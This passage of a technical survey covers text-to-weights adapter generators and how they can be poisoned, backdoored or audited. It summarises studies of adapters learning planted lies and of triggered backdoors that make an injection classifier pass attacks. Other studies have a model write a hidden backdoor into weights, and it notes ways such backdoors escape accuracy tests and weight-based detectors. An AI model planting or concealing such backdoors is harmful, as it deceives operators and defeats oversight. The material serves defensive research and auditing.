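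The retrieval part of this result also applies to a system that fetches documents and then converts them, because the fetching works the same way. It's less certain that the model would then adopt the false claim. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, unboosted Doc-to-LoRA adapters seldom overrode the base model's strongest prior knowledge but stored nearly all facts about invented companies and people. Strong prior knowledge may therefore protect a generator from lies about water or Paris, but not about an unfamiliar supplier. Boosting the adapter so that it overrides prior knowledge more often would weaken that protection.

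In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026) studied what happens when a model's weights are trained directly on incoming claims. They trained LoRA adapters on a stream of true and false statements, some about invented people and some about real facts. Many continual-learning methods select whatever most surprises the model. Lies about facts the model already knows are very surprising, and a learner that used this rule absorbed 99% to 100% of them. A learner given the same amount of training on randomly chosen claims absorbed 89% of them.

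They tried several checks, and each had a different weakness:

- **Testing unrelated knowledge.** After each batch, the system tested the model on other facts and undid the update if the score had dropped too far. With a judge that was right 70% of the time, lies made up 14.7% of the learned claims with this test and 15.3% without it. A lie about one fact hardly affects answers about others.
- **Asking a language model to judge each claim.** Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 1% of lies, but rejected almost every true claim that came without a source. Two smaller judges also rejected most legitimate updates even when a trusted source supported them.
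- **Comparing the claim with the original model's beliefs.** This held back 76% of lies about known facts and 27% of true new facts. It could not separate lies from real changes in the world, and lies about invented people passed as easily as truths about them.
- **Accepting contradictions only from a trusted source.** Combined with the other checks, this reduced lies to 23 per 1,000 learned claims, compared with 41 for a judge alone. When an attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies about known facts, the rate rose to 65.

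Metales and Grabenheinrich conclude that none of these signals is enough on its own to establish whether a claim is true. They recommend accepting contradictions only from sources that the claim's author does not control, and they consider retrieval the safer default for facts that change often or may need to be removed.

An optimizer trained these adapters, so the exact rates may not hold for adapters that a generator produces. The comparison with unrelated knowledge is still likely to apply, because it concerns the test and not how the weights were made. The lie detection is less useful for policies, because a rule like "Never state a dose" is neither true nor false, so a judge can't verify it. The operator has to ask who wrote the rule and whether they had the authority to.

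### Backdoored adapters and edited weights

Even a small adapter can contain hidden behavior. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested this on adapters for a model that labels prompts as harmless or as injection attacks. Poisoning a few percent of the training examples made the adapter label attacks as harmless 100% of the time when a trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 96%, the same as for a clean adapter.

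Lelle detected most of the poisoned adapters by running each one on a set of varied phrases and looking for unusual changes in its answers. The test separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters without flagging any clean ones. The same threshold worked on a larger model and on one from a different family. A detector based on the adapter's weights did equally well on the original model but poorly on the larger one.

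These findings apply fully to downloaded adapters. They also make it plausible that an adapter written by a poisoned generator could contain a backdoor, since the file has the same form. By temporarily replacing parts of the model's internal activity, Lelle traced the behavior mainly to the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers, and most strongly to their down-projection matrices, which are the matrices Doc-to-LoRA changes. But Lelle chose the poisoned examples for each adapter directly. Someone poisoning a generator would have to teach it to reproduce the behavior across thousands of descriptions, and nobody has shown how hard that is.

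A backdoor might also look different in a generated adapter. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters concentrate their changes in fewer directions than fine-tuned adapters do, so a detector calibrated on fine-tuned adapters may not work on generated ones.

Other research uses general-purpose language models to edit weights directly. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five such models a network's weights and a written description of the backdoor to add. The models received no examples of the task and could not run the network they were changing. All five succeeded on a small network for handwritten digits, but only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on an image classifier and on a small language model that sorts news articles.

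On the news model, Astra's edits raised the backdoor's success rate from under 2% to 100%. Accuracy on normal articles changed by less than one percentage point, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. The study checked for the backdoor by testing the edited model with the trigger, which a defender normally wouldn't know.

This is the most direct evidence that a written description can become a hidden, conditional behavior without any training. It differs from the threat to generators because the attacker needs write access to the weights and the description states the malicious goal openly to a very capable model. There's no evidence yet that a generator trained to store documents, like Doc-to-LoRA's, can turn a description of a backdoor into a working backdoor.

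### Agents that change one another's weights

Some recent systems let an agent supply weights as part of its normal work. *Good Agentic Friends Do Not Just Give Verbal Advice* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TFLOW, in which two agents process a question and a generator turns their internal activations into a temporary adapter for a third agent. The third agent writes the answer without seeing any message from the others, and the system then discards the adapter.

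TFLOW scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher than a single agent on five benchmarks. It scored 1 to 10 points lower than three agents exchanging text, but processed 71% to 83% fewer tokens. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of readable messages "may complicate debugging, attribution, and safety auditing". A person can read an exchange between agents to see which one introduced a bad idea, but can't learn this by reading a pair of matrices.

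The short lifetime is a real protection, since each new question starts from the unmodified model. Within one answer, however, a bad contribution could have a large effect. TFLOW adds the agents' updates together in shares that sum to one, and calculates each share from that agent's own activations:

share of agent i = exp(g(Cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(g(Cⱼ))

The function g computes a score for each agent i from its activations, Cᵢ. Two agents with equal scores each get a 50% share. If hostile text raised one agent's score by 3, its share would rise to about 95%. The experiments used only copies of one frozen model with different role prompts, so this becomes a greater concern if developers extend the method to outside agents.

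A helpful adapter is also not necessarily the right one for the question. When Bao and colleagues attached adapters generated for other tasks, the receiving agent still scored higher than it did alone.

*WeAct* (2026) gives an agent tools to load adapters from a registry and drop them while it works. Developers can add abilities by adding registry entries. An attacker might also add entries, or might use an ordinary prompt injection, which requires no malicious weights, to make the agent load an adapter that doesn't suit the task.

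In *Don't Retrain, Remix* (2026), an agent explores a website and writes a manual for it. A small network then uses the manual's embedding to set the proportions for mixing a fixed set of adapters. The website's owner can therefore influence the agent's weights by changing the site. But the owner can change only the proportions, and the developer has already had a chance to test each adapter. This gives the owner much less control than a generator that can write new matrices would.

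Agents also edit the weights of models that the public uses. In *Weight Coding*, Hou, Yang and Qu (2026) had language-model agents edit Pinterest's image search model. In live tests, saves per user from the edited search results rose by 8.4% to 10.7%. The edited model needed no changes to the software that serves it, so any safety check has to happen before the new weights go in, because nothing downstream will show that they changed.

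### Defenses

The most effective precaution is probably to convert into parameters only text that the operator would accept as an instruction. Untrusted documents can stay in the prompt, where filters can scan them and the model can tell where they came from. This uses more tokens, but the difference is sometimes small. In Derehag's test with user memories, converting the condensed memory reduced the median memory text per request by 14%, from 10,159 tokens to 8,736, because the records of individual interactions stayed in the prompt anyway. Derehag found little reason to prefer adapters to text in that setting, even without considering attacks.

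Separating trusted from untrusted text requires tracing the text to its original source. A memory system that condenses conversations into procedures may turn a sentence from a web page into something that looks like the user's own preference. Operators should therefore record the source of each memory entry before condensing it. With every adapter, they should also keep the text it was generated from, that text's author and the generator's version.

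Limiting an adapter's strength reduces how far any text can move the model. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a generator with such a limit built in, apparently to control the size of its changes and not for security. It restricts every entry of A and B to between −1 and 1 and calculates the update as

ΔW = αcBA / r

with α = 8, c = 0.01 and r = 4. Each entry of BA is a sum of four products, so it can't exceed 4, and no single weight can change by more than 8 × 0.01 × 4 / 4 = 0.08. That is a firm guarantee about each number, but a weak one about behavior, since all the weights in a matrix can change at once. Wang and colleagues' edits show that changing 0.02% of a model's weights can be enough for a backdoor.

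A lower rank may also help a little. With the same amount of poison, Lelle's attack succeeded 53% of the time at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32, while ordinary accuracy was about the same. More poison might well make the attack as successful at rank 8. Any limit on strength also weakens legitimate rules, particularly those that contradict the base model's default behavior. Operators could use a stricter limit for less trusted text.

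Making adapters expire limits how long a successful injection lasts. TFLOW's adapters last for one answer, and Wen and colleagues build adapters from stored text only when needed. Rebuilding an adapter lets the operator review the text again, but it reproduces the injection if nobody checks it. An injection is harder to remove from a memory that blends many sessions into one adapter, because there may be no separate part to delete.

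An adapter removed in the middle of a conversation can still affect the model's output, because a language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and those results reflect its weights at the time. In Derehag's experiment with eight documents, removing the seven irrelevant adapters only when the model began its response raised the F1 score from 0.198 to 0.313, still far below the 0.740 it reached without them. *WeAct* rebuilds these stored results after every change of weights, and an operator who withdraws a suspicious adapter should do the same.

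Testing before use is necessary but can easily miss a backdoor. If a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, a test with 500 inputs has only about a 5% chance of including it:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 0.049

Varied phrases like Lelle's improve the odds. It makes sense to run a large test of this kind on a generator once, across many descriptions, and repeat it whenever the generator changes. Each new adapter then needs a shorter test that covers refusals and subjects outside its description.

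Injected behavior may be hard to distinguish from ordinary interference. Even an adapter made from a harmless sentence can change answers to unrelated questions, so a difference from the base model is weak evidence of injection. Because generators can make an adapter in under a second, an operator could instead remove each paragraph of a document in turn, generate a new adapter, and compare its answers with those of the full document's adapter on the same questions. If removing a paragraph about breakfast hours changed the answers about competing hotels, that paragraph would be worth inspecting. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would not find a backdoor in the generator, which would be present in both adapters.

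## Whether the text can serve as a record of what the weights do

A written policy is a convenient record because a compliance officer can approve it, compare it with last month's version and see who changed which sentence. Ordinary fine-tuning also leaves a record in its training data, but *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that this data is often unpublished or too large to work with directly.

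A readable record is useful only if the text controls the weights. The best evidence that it can comes from Program-as-Weights, which compiles specifications of small text functions. On its own benchmark, adapters generated from each specification scored 73.8%, while the best single adapter trained on the same data scored 52.1%. This difference is much larger than the two points that descriptions added in Text-to-LoRA, though some of it may come from the prompt, which restates the specification.

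### An agent that changes through written feedback

vSFT, which Wen and colleagues published in November 2026, goes furthest in treating text as the master copy. An agent attempts a task, and if it fails, a supervisor (another language model, or the agent's own model) reads what happened and writes two things: a diagnosis of the mistake and a reusable piece of procedure. A generator turns this feedback into an adapter for the next attempt. The agent's prompt contains only the task and its own actions so far, so all the guidance has to come from the weights.

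The weights at attempt t are

W_t = W + αBA, where (B, A) = H(p, F, M_t)

Here p is the system prompt, F is a set of worked examples, M_t is the most recent feedback and H is the generator. Each new adapter replaces the last one instead of adding to it. In vSFT, the current weights depend only on the current text and the generator, whereas in reinforcement learning they depend on every earlier training step. A reviewer who wants to know why a vSFT agent changed between attempts 3 and 4 can therefore compare two short documents.

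Wen and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion weights, acting as its own supervisor, on the household game ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online store. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, one attempt | 57.2 | 18.8 |
| Feedback in the prompt, up to ten attempts | 78.8 | 30.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 84.0 | 44.2 |
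| Reinforcement learning (GiGPO) | 75.8 | 50.0 |
| vSFT, first attempt | 64.7 | 24.5 |
| vSFT, up to ten attempts | 92.7 | 49.0 |

Written feedback worked much better when it was turned into weights than when it was put in the prompt. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because the reinforcement learning agents had only one attempt per task. When an agent trained with GiGPO got nine attempts, it completed 86.1% of ALFWorld tasks, and adding vSFT raised this to 88.7%.

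These scores measure whether the agent finished the task, not whether it followed the feedback. Wen and colleagues trained the generator on actions from successful attempts, so it could have learned to produce adapters that help with household tasks generally. One of their experiments suggests that some of the benefit is general. They merged the adapters from one set of tasks into a single adapter and attached it to the agent for a different set, and the agent still did substantially better than vSFT's first attempt. The feedback may contain procedures that transfer to other tasks, or the adapters may share something that isn't described in the text.

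Another of their tests shows more clearly how much a text can leave out about what the weights do. They generated an adapter from the ALFWorld system prompt and examples, then ran the model on SCBench, a set of long-document tasks unrelated to household chores. The score for looking up values by their keys fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while the score on multiple-choice questions in English rose from 17.8 to 64.3. The average fell from 44.3 to 38.6. A reader of the household instructions could not have predicted either large change.

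### What the text leaves out

The description is one of several inputs that determine how an adapted model behaves:

output = f( x ; W + αH(e(c), s) )

An adapted model's output for a user's input x depends not only on the approved text c but also on the text encoder e, the generator H, the random seed s, the strength α and the base weights W, none of which appears in the text. To reproduce the model's behavior, an operator has to keep these five items as well as c.

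| What to keep | Why the text alone is not enough |
|---|---|
| The exact description, including any version a model rewrote | The generator may receive the rewritten version |
| The text encoder and its tokenizer | A different encoder gives the same words different numbers |
| The generator's weights and code | Retraining changes the adapter for every description |
| The base model's weights and number format | The adapter is a correction to one particular model |
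| The strength, the list of adapted matrices and any merging method | These decide how far the adapter moves the model |
| Random seeds and sampling settings | Some generators and most chat models use random numbers |
| The rest of the prompt and any other adapters | They can override or add to the adapter |
| The adapter file and its hash | It is the only direct record of what the operator deployed |

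The developer approves a specification, but Program-as-Weights runs on a rewritten version, which is easy to overlook. An off-the-shelf model writes this restatement, which goes into the prompt and is also given to the generator. If the restatement drops an exception, the developer won't see that in the approved specification. The restatement does make the system more tolerant of careless writing. Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the specifications lowered average accuracy only from 66.9% to 66.1%. When the specifications contained many typos, a version that used the original text scored 4.5 points lower than one that used the restatement.

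Number formats matter less, at least on average. Zhang and colleagues compressed their adapters from 162 megabytes to 23 and the base model to about half its size, and accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. Compressing the base model further, to 4 bits per weight, lowered accuracy by about 1.4 points. Individual answers could still have changed, with new correct answers offsetting new errors, so an operator should test the compressed version that users will receive.

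Keeping the adapter file is the simplest protection. A thousand 23-megabyte files take up only 23 gigabytes. An operator who keeps only the text also needs a working copy of the old generator, which may be impossible to get if someone else runs it. Zhang and colleagues criticize commercial language models because providers can update them silently, but their own software sends each specification to a compiler service that could change in the same way. Saving the compiled file protects a developer from such a change, which could alter the result of recompiling from the text.

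### An unchanged policy and a new generator

Suppose a clinic's approved policy says "Answer questions about medicines, but never state a dose for a child". All the numbers in this example are invented. Let m be the log-odds of a refusal when a parent asks for a dose, so the model refuses with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = b + αs

The base model is more likely to answer than to refuse, with b = −2. At strength α = 1, the adapter from the first version of the generator shifts the log-odds by s = 4, so m = 2 and the model refuses 88% of the time.

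The vendor then retrains the generator on more question-answering tasks. Accuracy on general medicine questions rises from 81% to 84%, so the clinic adopts the update and regenerates its adapters. The new adapter shifts the log-odds by only 2.5, so m = 0.5 and the model refuses 62% of the time. If a thousand parents ask in a month, the number who receive a dose rises from about 119 to about 378.

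The policy file has not changed, so comparing versions shows no difference, and the approval still looks valid. Raising the strength to 1.6 would restore the old refusal rate, because 1.6 × 2.5 = 4, but it would also amplify the adapter's other effects, and the policy doesn't include the strength either.

Retraining a generator can change what the same kind of text does, as Wen and colleagues found with the published Doc-to-LoRA generator. The original generator's adapters had almost no successes on their agent tasks. After further training, the generator produced adapters that completed 64.7% of ALFWorld tasks on the first attempt. The new training data came only from ALFWorld, but when given technical specifications for the format of a data file, the retrained generator also produced adapters that complied more often than the original's.

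These changes were intended improvements, but they show that a generator update can change behavior as much as a new policy would, so it needs the same approval. The clinic could keep serving the old adapter file, which the update doesn't change, until it has run both adapters on the same questions and reviewed every question where the answers differ.

### Inspecting the weights

An auditor might hope to skip the text and examine the adapter itself. The first obstacle is the one that made adapters hard to copy: many different pairs of A and B give the same update. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before doing anything else. They factor each matrix into a part with perpendicular columns of length 1 (Q) and a small square part (R):

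B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

The product in the middle is only r by r, or 8 by 8 for a rank-8 adapter. Its singular value decomposition gives a standard form for the whole update:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term detects one direction v in the matrix's input, writes one direction u to its output, and has a strength σ. In the earlier rank-1 example, with B = (2, 1) and A = (3, 5), the original and the sign-flipped version both have σ = √5 × √34 ≈ 13.0 and the same directions, once a convention fixes the signs. The calculation takes under a millisecond per matrix. An operator could also use it to check whether a regenerated adapter makes the same update as the stored one.

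Han and colleagues then trained a network to infer an adapter's properties from these terms, without running the base model. It was very good at predicting scores, with an average error of 0.32 percentage points when predicting the accuracy of adapters trained on a school science test. It was much worse at identifying content. When it had to work out which emotions were expressed in the comments an adapter was trained on, its AUROC was 61%, where guessing gives 50%, and its macro-averaged F1 score was 5.7 out of 100.

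A safety auditor needs the second kind of information more than the first. The test of predicted scores also used adapters for a single task that differed mainly in their training settings, so it is closer to grading adapters than to finding out what they do. Han and colleagues recommend using such tools as analytical aids, not as definitive judgments about a model's capability, intent or safety.

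Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, looked specifically for signs of harmful training. Paul trained 38 adapters for one model with 3 billion weights. Some came from ordinary fine-tuning on good responses, and others from preference training with the labels reversed, so that the model learned to prefer either harmful or unhelpful responses. A simple classifier received the size, shape and direction of each adapter's update in every layer.

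It separated all the groups perfectly, including the two kinds of reversed training, which differed only in their data. Across 24 adapters, its suspicion score also had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the model complied with harmful requests. The test sets had only two to five adapters per group, so the perfect separation is weaker evidence than it might seem.

The correlation also comes mostly from the gap between normal and reversed training. The classifier gave scores close to 1 to both kinds of reversed adapter, those trained to prefer harmful responses and those trained to prefer unhelpful ones. But compliance with harmful requests averaged 26.6% for the first kind and only 15.3% for the second, compared with 11.2% for normal adapters. A high score therefore shows that an adapter differs from normal ones, but not necessarily that it is dangerous in the way the auditor fears.

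### Whether such detectors work on generated adapters

Almost all the evidence for weight inspection comes from adapters trained with an optimizer. For example, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of clean and poisoned adapters on three model families, but leaves to future work stronger changes in the data and attackers who try to evade the detector. Yang and colleagues found that generated adapters concentrate their weight changes in fewer directions than optimizer-trained ones.

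Paul's study shows that a detector can fail badly when the method of making adapters changes. Paul calculated ten of the adapters instead of training them, by measuring a direction in the model's activations and writing it straight into the adapter. The classifier trained on reversed preferences rated all ten as healthier than every reversed adapter, for an AUC of 0. However, the calculated adapters that Paul tested on harmful requests produced only incoherent text, so the failure may have more to do with broken adapters than with new methods in general. Nobody seems to have run the same test with a working generator.

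The obvious remedy is to calibrate the detector on adapters from the same generator. A generator can produce thousands of adapters with little compute, so harmless examples are easy to get, but harmful ones are harder because someone has to confirm that each one changes the model's behavior. Calibration also fails if the generator is poisoned. Paul's most informative measurements compared an adapter's directions with the average for healthy adapters. If a generator puts the same hidden behavior into every adapter, that behavior becomes part of the average, and no individual adapter will look unusual.

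*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that could avoid this problem. The method fine-tunes a model once to show a trait, such as flattery, and once to show the opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other to get a direction for the trait. An auditor could measure how far a generated adapter points in that direction. The evidence that this detects bad traits is preliminary, and the method works only for traits that someone thought to look for.

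### Asking a language model to read the weights

General-purpose language models can now do some of this work. In addition to the edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B described earlier, Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks and asked what the networks did. Without tools, it identified the game each of four networks played. For one with 17,253 weights, it correctly answered Breakout with 99% confidence.

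Part of this was easier than it sounds because the networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", as Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. A few lines of code turn the first layer into a picture in which most of the games are recognizable. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, repeated one of the examples with a much smaller model, so the ability is not confined to the strongest systems.

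In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) sorts the experiments by the strength of their evidence. The edit to the Qwen model is among the best measured. Its rise on MATH-500 was measured on many test problems, the logs are public, and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model and reran its evaluation. Maier also considers the networks that Astra wrote from scratch to play simple games well measured, because each played at least a thousand games. The evidence for the identification results is weaker because they consist of only four correct answers about games and three about shapes.

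Even the edit comes from a single run at each limit on passes through the model, and the scores don't rise steadily as the limit increases. The run that allowed 25 passes scored 14.1% on MATH-500, compared with 48.1% for the run that allowed 50. On the instruction-following test, the 25-pass run scored 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% from a run with 10 passes.

The experiment closest to a safety audit is one of the weakest. Astra had to work out which of two versions of a small language model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. It failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see which words the models attended to in texts it chose, it picked correctly for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

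Size is another obstacle. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, notes that Astra read raw weights without tools only for networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, Astra could write Python. A Text-to-LoRA adapter has about 20 times as many weights as the largest network Astra read without tools. An adapter's weights also modify a base model, so they mean little without it.

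The Qwen edit does show what a well-understood weight change looks like. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reports that Astra compared the model's activations on looping and productive text to find a direction u that marks looping. It then changed 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers so that their output pushed away from u. This changed 131,072 weights in total, or 0.016% of the model. Barry found that a standard optimization method could choose which columns to change and by how much, with equally good results and an eighth as many changed weights.

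Anyone can describe this edit in a sentence because it writes a single direction with a known meaning in each layer. A rank-8 adapter for 64 matrices can write 512 directions, and nobody knows what most of them mean.

### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel and colleagues trained a model to report how its weights have changed. They first made 4,760 small adapters, each of which makes the model bring up a certain topic, such as basketball, but only if the message begins with a secret code. They then trained one more adapter that can be added to any of these modified models to make it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

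On 100 adapters held back from training, the answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic. When another language model guessed the topic from each modified model's replies to 20 ordinary questions, it scored 1.38, because the questions did not contain the code. The method still scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character of a kind absent from training.

This is the most promising evidence that inspection can find something behavioral tests miss. It also suggests that generated adapters could be checked directly by converting a description into weights, having the model describe the change, and comparing the two texts. Nobody appears to have tried this, and the method would first need training on generated adapters. Goel and colleagues found that an interpreter trained to name hidden topics was essentially useless for summarizing news stories that a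 model had learned. An interpreter might also name a policy's subject correctly but leave out its exceptions, and a reviewer would find that omission hard to notice.

### Testing each clause

For now, the most reliable way to check whether an adapter follows its description is to test its behavior one clause at a time. The auditor splits the description into clauses and writes four groups of questions for each: ordinary cases where the clause applies, cases just outside it, cases covered by an exception, and unrelated questions. For the clinic's policy, these might be a dose for a child of 8, a dose for a 19-year-old, a request from a pharmacist if the policy exempts pharmacists, and a question about opening hours. The auditor can then use the paraphrases and one-word edits described earlier to check whether the wording matters.

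Evaluators should put each question to the base model without the text, the base model with the text in its prompt, and the adapted model. Comparing the answers helps locate the cause of a failure.

| Base model | With the text in the prompt | With the adapter | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The adapter carries the clause |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clause got lost in the conversion |
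| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The wording is unclear, or the model can't do what it asks |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The generator's training helped more than the prompt did |
| Right | Right | Right | The question shows nothing about the adapter |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The adapter damaged something that already worked |

The result in the fifth row will be common for safety policies, and an auditor who counts those questions as passes will overestimate how much of the policy the generator encoded in the weights. In the first and fourth rows, the adapter might give the right answers because of something the generator adds to every adapter. The auditor can check for this by running the same questions with an adapter generated from an unrelated description.

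The scoring needs checking too. In Paul's study, an automatic safety classifier labeled 99.4% of the responses from one group of adapters unsafe. But the responses were meaningless repetition, and when GPT-4o checked 300 of them, it rated none harmful. A person should read a sample from each group of questions, especially where the results are extreme.

Even a perfect result leaves room for failures. If a model passes all n independent questions about a clause, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies

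(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n

A model that passes all 100 test questions for a clause could still fail 3% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions for that clause alone. A policy with 20 clauses needs 2,000 questions at 100 each, and it has 190 pairs of clauses that could interfere with each other. Operators will have to focus most of their testing on the clauses where a failure would do the most harm.

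The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble what users will ask, and it doesn't account for secret triggers. Goel and colleagues' hidden topics went undetected after 20 questions, and 20,000 questions without the trigger code would probably have done little better. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) notes that a backdoor can be obvious in a model's behavior and faint in its weights, or the other way round, which is a good reason to test both.

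Audit results apply only to the setup the auditor tested, so the operator should file them under the adapter's hash, the base model and the settings, not under the policy's name.
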